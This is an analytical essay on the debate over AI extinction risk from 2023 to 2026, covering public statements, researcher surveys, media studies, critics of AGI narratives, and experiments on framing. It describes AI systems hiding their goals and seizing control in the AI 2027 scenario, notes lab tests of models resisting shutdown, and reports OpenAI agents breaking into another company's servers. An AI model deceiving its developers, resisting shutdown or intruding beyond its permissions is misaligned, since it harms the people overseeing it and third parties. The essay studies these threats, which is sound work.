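The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) on 30 May. It had asked people to sign a single 22-word sentence, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed, as did Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. No leader of Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, signed. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person.

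DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that, according to a preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was kept short to make this easier. The statement was also easy to sign because it was short and asked for no particular action, and so the center obtained signatures from the people best placed to act. Altman could agree that reducing the risk of extinction was a priority without agreeing to stop training anything, whereas the pause letter would have committed him to halting OpenAI's main work.

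The sentence doesn't give the size of the risk either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction could deserve to be a global priority, because so much is at stake. But the center headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about the size of the danger. Vincent wrote in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, for Australia's ABC, that the biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether it was all a marketing ploy, and other critics complained that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already doing.

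On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She could present the fear as the settled concern of an industry and its scientists, whereas a politician who quoted Hawking in 2014 on the end of the human race would have been citing one famous man's opinion.

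Her proposals had little to do with extinction. She wanted parliament to pass the EU's AI Act soon and called for an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, like the one that reports to governments on climate change. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups. Opening them to start-ups would be a strange response from someone who thought faster progress might kill everyone, but it makes sense if she used the warning mainly to show that AI was important enough to need European rules and European companies. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) began its report with the panel and mentioned the warning as background.

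### A scenario, a book and a call for prohibition

The 2023 statements gave almost no account of how extinction would happen. *AI 2027*, published online in April 2025, described a path to it nearly month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In their scenario, an invented company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research until, in 2027, its models do nearly all the work and hide that their aims differ from the company's. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing out of fear of China, and a few years later the machines kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, switches to models it can understand better, and leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

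*AI 2027* offered a forecast rather than a programme, and invited readers to write rival scenarios. The New York Times covered it when it came out, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said in May that he had read it. The scenario is essentially Good's intelligence explosion with dates added, and the dates made it persuasive. A reader can picture a worried employee in October 2027 more easily than an exponent greater than 1. But each added detail makes a story less likely to be true. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%. Its authors knew this, and some of them thought even at the time that 2027 was a little early.

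Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long studied the dangers of superintelligence, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI behaves well in training, without choosing the drives that produce this behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet, energy-rich food. People then invented sweeteners that taste good but provide no energy. In the same way, a machine might behave kindly in training and, once it had more options, prefer something that only resembled kindness.

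This is a better argument than Bostrom's remark that simple goals are easier to build in, because it fits the way companies actually make language models. It gives good reason to doubt that pleasant behaviour in training guarantees good aims, but it doesn't come close to justifying the certainty of the title. Evolution also left most people fond of their children, and developers can test and retrain a model, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on weaker machines may not carry over to the first one strong enough to resist correction, and that nobody would get a second try. This is a serious worry, but it makes disaster possible or perhaps likely, not certain.

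*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called for an international ban on building superintelligence, enforced through controls on the most powerful chips and, if necessary, by force. The book became a bestseller. It frightened some reviewers, while others found it overheated.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had proposed something close to this in his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), but with more room for useful machines. He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would allow systems that have one or two of these but not all three. For example, a superhuman program for folding proteins would be legal. Governments would enforce the limit by capping the computing power used to train and run AI. He warns that machines with all three would be a "replacement species",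 and that many of the other dangers would remain even if alignment were solved.

On 22 October his institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Many headlines led with the royal couple.

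Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign this one. Like the institute's earlier request, which they also did not sign, it asked for something that would have restricted their companies.

### What AI researchers expect

Under the October statement, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone built it. They currently disagree about how dangerous it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is the largest survey of them. For the survey, AI Impacts wrote in October 2023 to people who had published at leading AI conferences. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

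AI Impacts asked each participant one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause it, and another estimated the probability that this would happen within the next 100 years. The median answer in both groups was 5%. The third group estimated the probability that an inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and the median answer was 10%.

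These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning a failure of control brought a particular disaster to mind and made it seem more probable. The difference may also look bigger than it is, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1, 5 and 10, and a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

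AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that the three wordings are a check on each other, and that a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance overall. This is correct but limited. The answers are consistent in that every wording produced a median well above zero and well below 50%. But the average answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. A journalist could therefore defensibly summarize the same answers as "researchers think there is a 5% chance" or "researchers think there is a 16% chance".

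The year before, the same project had instead asked participants to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that the median for the worst outcome was again 5%. But participants may have put a little in each category simply because it was listed, and "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction.

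Wording affected date estimates much more. *AI Impacts Survey*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses two questions from 2023 that ought to have had similar answers. Researchers' middle estimate was 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 for when machines could fully automate every occupation. It is hard to see what work would remain for people in the 69 years between. Mowshowitz would disregard the later date, but the gap may equally suggest that many researchers had no settled view and formed one in response to the wording.

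Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers objected to the survey's framing and to its funding links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. The low response rate is another concern, because people who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer questions about it. Expertise in a field such as image recognition also doesn't teach researchers how likely governments are to lose control of a superintelligence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts knew little about basic AI safety ideas, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them.

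### How much of the news was about extinction

Researchers also counted what newspapers printed during these years. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, picked out 16,312 that reported some negative effect of AI and sorted the effects by kind:

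| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights | 32.9% | invasion of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | trusting AI over human judgement |
| Content safety | 8.3% | sexual images, help with making weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | extinction, loss of control leading to war |
| Environmental | 1.9% | carbon emissions, mining for rare metals |

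An article could be counted in several rows. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, which is 7% of those that mentioned a harm but less than 3% of all the AI articles collected. Even in the two years of the letters, a reader was far more likely to see a warning about jobs, privacy or fake news. The share mentioning existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and lowest in Africa. It was also higher in outlets on the right (9.1%) than in those on the left (6.8%).

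The figures are rough. Allaham and his colleagues checked GPT-4o's sorting against their own on 1,060 examples and found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They kept only the six kinds of risk it sorted fairly reliably. Their software also couldn't read articles behind paywalls, so the count leaves out much of what subscribers saw.

A bigger difficulty in using the table to measure the fear of machine dominance is that much of that fear is counted in rows other than existential risk. Economic risks alone, which include job losses, appeared in 25.3% of the articles, three and a half times as many as existential ones. Displacement is among the most common worries about AI in the press. A story about financial systems growing too complex for anyone to control counts as societal, and one about people relying on machines for their decisions counts as cognitive, though both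 describe the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The study therefore shows that extinction was a minor theme, but not that losing out to machines was.

A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), looked more closely at six countries. It found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other people misusing AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about its social, economic and environmental harms. In a story about misuse, a person is still in charge of the machine, so even the most alarming one needn't involve a machine taking over.

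João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how the New York Times, the Dutch paper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo told the story of AI from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their findings. In all three newspapers they found a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over a technology, and journalists take part in the struggle as well as assessing it. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change also appeared in all three. Magalhães and Smit reject the common complaint that journalists simply hyped AI.

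The coverage dramatised what Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI would certainly transform everything, though nobody knew how. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist AI altogether. A Nieman Lab commentary makes nearly the opposite complaint, that newsrooms are failing to take AGI seriously, as they once failed with climate change. Both complaints may be right. If AI is inevitable, there is little point in asking whether to build it, which was the question the pause letter raised.

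Magalhães and Smit were interpreting articles, so their work can't show how common the drama was in the press generally. But as with the famous headlines of earlier years, a few articles may have had more influence than their number suggests. An article that compares AI to the atom bomb gives readers a way to think about AI in general, while one about a biased hiring program covers only that program.

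### Whether coverage changes what people believe

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, examined how exposure to AI in news and entertainment is associated with beliefs about AGI. They drew on cultivation theory, which holds that people who see a lot of one picture of the world in the media come to expect the world to match it. The theory distinguishes what people estimate, such as how soon AGI will arrive, from how they feel about it. Lim and colleagues argue that news and science fiction work along different routes, some through thought and some through emotion. That is plausible, since *The Terminator* doesn't tell viewers when AGI will arrive but may well leave them uneasy. An association can't establish it, though, because fear of AI may also affect what people read and watch, and anxious people may both fear AI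 more and read more alarming news about it.

An experiment can separate the effect of coverage from people's preferences in what they read by assigning articles at random. In May 2024, American researchers surveyed 3,165 people, matched to the national population by age, sex, race, education and region. One group read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve health, jobs, education and public safety. Another read a 405-word article on how AI would make them worse. A control group read only a one-line definition of AI. Everyone then rated AI's likely effects on a scale from 1 to 7.

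Compared with the control group, readers of the favourable article gave ratings 0.40 points higher, and readers of the unfavourable one gave ratings 0.80 points lower. The unfavourable article also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for regulation by 0.21. The favourable article raised support for development by 0.24 points and did not reduce support for regulation. The unfavourable article therefore had two to three times as large an effect on ratings and support for development. The largest shift after reading a single page was about an eighth of the scale.

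The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skim. If impatient people feel differently about AI, the groups no longer match. Comparing readers of the two articles with each other avoids most of this problem. They differed by 1.20 points, so the framing clearly mattered. People answered straight after reading, however, so the result doesn't show how long the effect lasted. The articles also dealt with jobs, schools and surveillance, and the effect may not carry over to warnings about extinction.

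An experiment from before ChatGPT did mention the end of humanity, and the effect was much smaller. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave people a single sentence saying either that AI could solve the world's problems or that it brought dangers that might end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves, but they changed the effect of the words beside them. The effect may have been weak because the text was so short, or because people find it harder to take in the end of humanity than losing their job.

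Even warnings about job losses don't always make people more worried. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which some people read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, others in 2030 and others in 2060. Those given 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". If so, arguments about when AGI will arrive, which take up much of the debate among experts, may hardly affect how worried the public is.

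On 11 March 2026, Soares tested the effect of his case on an audience at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

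The median could move only in large steps, because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. There was no control group, and some people may have felt that they ought to look persuaded after the talk. The audience was also unusual, having chosen to attend a talk about the book. Its median beforehand was ten times that of the AI researchers, though the researchers had not been asked to assume that nobody would intervene.

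Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of Kestin's objections. One of these was that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

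## The dispute over whether AGI is a forecast, a sales pitch or a myth, 2023 to 2026

Kestin and Soares argued about what machines would do. Other critics ask instead why so many people tell this story and who gains from it. Most of these critics are social scientists, journalists or AI researchers concerned with the technology's present harms. They make four claims, often without distinguishing them: that the story serves the companies selling AI, that it descends from some unusual philosophical movements, that it works like a conspiracy theory or a religion, and that it makes one future look inevitable. The claims need separate answers, because a person could accept any of them and reject the others. Even if all four were true, the forecast could still be correct.

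### Who gains from the story

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the big technology companies, wrote in "The AGI Mythology" (2025) that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Large models need vast spending on chips and data centres, and investors keep paying as long as AGI seems close. People also use the promise of AGI to excuse present harm. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has dismissed worries about data centre emissions by arguing that people won't organise themselves to solve climate change, while AGI might solve it for them. The institute observes that people selling earlier technical fixes at least had to show how their product would fix the problem.

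Hanna and Bender cite another sweeping promise, the suggestion by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that AI can solve the state's traffic and homelessness. They advise readers to respond to talk of the promise or threat of AGI by asking which problems the speaker wants to cover up. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) quotes an unnamed executive at an AI company who said that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away. The executive explained that if it were any further off, the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were much closer, there would be no point.

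This is good evidence about why companies talk as they do, but not about whether they are right. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, so nobody should take its word for it. But some drugs do work, and trials can show which ones.

Self-interest explains some warnings much better than others. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction but none of the letters whose demands would have restricted their companies. One would expect this of people marketing a product, but also of people who sincerely feared AI and trusted themselves more than their rivals to build it. Self-interest doesn't explain the warnings of Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and it poorly explains those of Yudkowsky and Soares, who have a book to sell but want to ban what the companies are trying to build. Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good worked out most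 of the argument before anyone had an AI product to sell.

The institute also charges that the people most afraid of AGI have done as much as anyone to speed it up. Some evidence supports this. According to Heaven, Yudkowsky introduced the investor Peter Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its first big backers. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. But a warning can be true even if it hastens the danger it describes. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American project that built one.

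### Where the ideas came from

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap a good deal, and several of them hope that technology will free people from the limits of the human body or spread humanity's descendants among the stars. Gebru and Torres connect the movements to both eugenics and the pursuit of AGI. Some of the same people have been involved in both the movements and the research. Globaia's summary of the paper quotes Goertzel in 2010 looking forward to "spacetime engineering and scientific 'future magic'".

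*The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a political scientist's review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, compares these thinkers to the alchemists whom Emperor Rudolf II supported in Prague. Farrell thinks their ideas matter because rulers are listening again. He concluded from off-the-record conversations that prominent people in the Biden administration had expected something loosely like Vinge's singularity. He thinks this was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced chips.

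Farrell is kinder to the believers than most critics are. He thinks the great majority are probably not unusually hypocritical, since ordinary engineers, unlike founders, have no funding round that depends on their beliefs. He also allows that the breakthroughs might not have happened without the visions. The sociologist Max Weber argued that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work hard and accumulate capital, which helped create the modern economy. A quest for eternal life may similarly have led to the funding of language models.

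The argument did come from these movements, but parts of it are older. Butler wrote his letter in 1863, and Wiener's bottle factory example has nothing to do with hopes of immortality. In any case, knowing where an idea came from does little to show whether it is true. Johannes Kepler, whom Rudolf II also employed, cast horoscopes, yet he correctly worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse.

Tracing an idea's ancestry is more useful for finding unchecked assumptions, and longtermism may have supplied one. In a review of academic papers on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe longtermism as the view that future lives are more valuable than present ones. Farrell's version, in which future lives count just as much, is closer to what longtermists usually say. Far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so on this view even a tiny chance of extinction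 can outweigh almost any present problem. Someone who rejects longtermism therefore has a reason to spend less on very unlikely disasters. But they can still worry about a fairly likely one, because even a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

### Conspiracy theory or religion

Heaven says that a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a hidden truth for believers to uncover and a hope of salvation, and he finds all three in talk of AGI. He grants that the comparison is imperfect and that the field has produced real, often astonishing results. His example of flexibility is the response to GPT-5, which disappointed many enthusiasts in the summer of 2025. They moved their predicted dates for AGI back rather than conclude that it was unattainable, or unattainable with a language model. Jeremy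 Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told Heaven about an Arizona group whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the others decided that every death was a kind of suicide.

One disappointing product is weak evidence against a forecast of AGI, and moving the date back is a sensible response to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical about sudden leaps to superintelligence, saw interest in their work surge after GPT-5 came out. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they called this strange, and suggested that readers won over by the disappointment might not have understood their thesis. The evidence soon moved the other way, as the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, rose steeply in the year after Heaven's article.

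Heaven is right that some forms of the belief can't be proved wrong. "AGI is coming" has no deadline, whereas Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years and was wrong. David Krueger, a researcher who expects AGI in perhaps five years, told Heaven that the charge of faith was "completely backwards", because the sceptics kept denying the obvious. Instead of trading this accusation, the two sides would learn more if each wrote down what a machine would have to do, and by when, to change their mind.

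*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) develops the comparison with religion. Stories about the end of the world tend to begin with a fallen world and a prophecy. A time of trials follows, then a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, then a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, the trials are unemployment and upheaval, the Antichrist is a deceptive superintelligence, and the rescuer is the engineer who solves alignment. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

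That doesn't follow, as one of Thelot's own examples shows. Thelot's example of a secular apocalypse is an asteroid that scientists work out how to divert at the last second. A warning about a real asteroid would fit the same pattern, and the right response would be to check it with a telescope. Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The list is a fair reason to distrust anyone who gives a date for the end of the world, but it could only contain failures, since nobody would be left to record a success. Most of its predictions also come from religious traditions. Unlike a prophecy from scripture, a claim that a model resists being shut down can be tested in a laboratory.

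### One future made to look inevitable

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes the excitement about AGI from an ordinary technological fad. Ordinary hype persuades people that they have only a short time to get in. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined later date, so nobody can check the promise now and investment continues. Its vagueness also helps it survive disappointment, because a company that promises to change everything can announce a new way of doing it, while a company that promises a better insulin is in trouble if the insulin doesn't work. Deep hype suits venture capital, which backs firms that are not yet profitable but might become enormous. It also lets investors present an extreme gamble as a duty to humanity.

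Calling AGI inevitable can discourage people from opposing it. Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, told Heaven that when something is framed as inevitable, people doubt both whether they should resist and whether they can. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, who writes that once we accept that AGI is inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built".

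Of the four claims, this one matters most in practice, because believing that AGI is inevitable can make it so. Each company builds because it expects the others to. But the criticism applies to people who say that nobody can stop AGI, and many of those who fear machine dominance say the opposite. The pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence both asked people to stop. Chalmers predicted superintelligence only "absent defeaters", and a ban would be a defeater. Also, not every possible technology gets developed. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of people, and as far as anyone knows nobody has done it, probably in part because it was not expected to be very profitable.

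### What the critics assume about the machines

All four claims are much weaker if AGI is on its way, because promoting a real product is ordinary advertising. Critics therefore usually also argue that the forecast has no technical basis, but later developments have undermined some of their evidence.

The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This counts against the expectation that bigger models would be enough, but not against AGI by other means. Companies have also changed their methods, for example with reasoning models.

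The institute also endorses a more fundamental objection, that AI can't create anything and can only "reflect, compress, even remix" what people have already made. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has since produced a proof in a part of number theory that goes back to a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős. Everyone who had worked on the subject since then had begun by translating the problem from analysis into probability, because this seemed natural. The model stayed with analysis and used a well-known function. Mathematicians build proofs out of known parts too, so if using a known function makes this proof a remix, being able only to remix doesn't restrict AI much.

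In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) writes that all existing AI systems are "undoubtedly" specific to one domain, and puts large language models in the same class as Go computers and translation software. He compares language models to parrots that repeat sequences of words according to statistical rules. GPT-6 Astra is not specific to one domain in the way a Go program is, though one might still call it narrow in Goertzel's sense. Rehak also complains that the milestones for AGI keep shifting, from beating the world chess champion to generating text, but one reason they shifted is that machines passed them.

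Rehak's argument about responsibility is stronger. He denies that AI systems have agency, because people set their goals from outside, and he worries that saying "the AI" decided something obscures the role of the companies that built and deployed it. OpenAI was responsible when its agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026. But a system without agency in Rehak's sense can still be dangerous. With Wiener's bottle factory and the machine that calculates pi, the danger comes from the goals people set.

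The institute's complaint about tests has also held up. It objects that the companies measure progress towards AGI with clear, closed-ended questions, and quotes Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who thinks such tests reward obedient students. Proving a theorem is also a closed-ended task, so the number theory result shows that a model can do original work where the answer can be checked, but not how well it would choose which questions to ask.

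### Eighty-one papers on existential risk

Bareis and colleagues looked for weak assumptions on the other side of the dispute. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and screening the abstracts and full texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what it assumed about the world in which AI develops.

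Bareis and colleagues found AGI "notoriously ill-defined" in these papers. Many of the papers measured AI against humans, often by its results in games and on benchmarks, and a considerable share tied the loss of control to consciousness or something like it. Many calculated probabilities. One paper argued that language agents could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%, and another proposed a 5% limit on acceptable risk. Almost none discussed the chips, money, politics and companies on which AI depends. Thorstad's paper on the singularity and one by Leggett were exceptions. Leggett's paper compared an AI beyond human control to the market economy, which it described as a machine that already manipulates people in pursuit of a return on capital.

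Much of this criticism is fair. Assuming that machines will become conscious before they become dangerous makes the argument harder to defend than it needs to be, because none of its five steps requires consciousness. Bareis and colleagues also have a point that putting a number on a guess makes it look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk were too unreliable to guide policy. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it, and if it does nothing, it is acting as though the risk were small.

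The review is less convincing when it concludes that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible possibilities. Bareis and colleagues mostly report their findings with words like "many" and "few", so it is hard to tell how many of the 81 papers had a given fault. They left out books, blogs and papers that weren't peer-reviewed, although they note that these dominate the debate. Above all, showing that these papers failed to establish the danger doesn't show that the danger is implausible. For that, Bareis and colleagues would have to examine the machines.

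The search was also too early to include the account of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025. That account is almost entirely about wages, taxes, companies and states, the matters that Bareis and colleagues found missing. The corpus also predates the break-in by OpenAI's agents and the scores on freelance work. The break-in and the scores don't prove that machines will take control, but a paper written now can draw on more than analogies with chess.

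### A poor goal, or a normal technology

Some critics object to making AGI a goal without taking a position on whether it is possible. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that this goal worsens six traps. These include assuming that people agree because they use the same word, running experiments that cannot fail because their aims are vague, and treating choices about what is valuable as purely technical. They also argue that researchers may adopt a goal because it is profitable or happens to suit the available hardware, and that experts in other fields and the people whom the technology will affect have little say in it.

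They call the remaining trap "generality debt". Technical debt is a shortcut in a program that takes more work to fix later. Calling a system general is a similar shortcut, because it puts off deciding what the system is for. It also makes the system hard to test. An engineer can load a bridge to its rated weight, but there are no standard operating conditions for a machine whose makers say it will work in any environment. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people.

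Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals instead of a single one, and the field's history partly supports them. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems. But the same history can also support the pursuit of AGI. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, told Heaven that talking about it in the early 2000s put a person "on the lunatic fringe", and that DeepMind's founders met a great deal of eye-rolling in 2010. If the field had pursued a wider range of goals then, it would have spent more on AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also admit that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps. Their advice is about which goals are worth pursuing, so it can't be refuted by building better models, but it also doesn't predict what the companies' models will be able to do in five years.

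Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer a rival forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they count even electricity and the internet as "normal." Their main point is that a technology changes society only as fast as people adopt it. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until decades later, when they rearranged their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring change just as gradually, with people keeping control and much of their work becoming supervision. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that there is no threshold of capability beyond which the effects would suddenly arrive.

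The evidence so far fits this view fairly well. AI scores on freelance work rose enormously in a year, with little visible effect on total employment. It is harder to tell whether slow adoption will last, because a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, might be able to redesign the factory around itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that redesigning a hospital takes permission as well as intelligence, but a firm with no patients and no regulator could move much faster.

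*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that their view still seems to allow for something very like AGI within a few decades, able to replace people in much of what they do. If that is right, they differ from the believers mainly over speed and control. They accept much of steps 1 and 2 but reject the claim in step 4 that ability quickly leads to power. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that their essay remains popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. Arguing from motive works no better against the sceptics than it does against the believers.

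### Whether talk of extinction distracts

In June 2023, after the sentence on extinction came out, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This common complaint doesn't depend on whether the doomsday is possible. Attention is limited, so time spent on extinction may be taken from biased software or faked images. The usual answer, summed up in the title of one reply to the editorial, *Big bang, low bar* (2024), is that a big enough disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether discussing it crowds out anything else.

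Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not in style.

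Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk did make people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The test of distraction is what the same headlines did to the ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. A distracting effect would appear as a minus sign:

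| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Measured again, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The only negative number is in the second row, from the May experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual significance test by luck even if none were true. After correction for this, the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Whichever headlines they had read, people in the June experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

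Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that frightening headlines make people care less about present harms. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that talk of existential risk distracts the public. It is weaker evidence about the version that worries most critics, that such talk takes up lawmakers' time. A person can rate every danger as serious, but a parliament that spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of coverage, although existential risk was a minor theme in that coverage.

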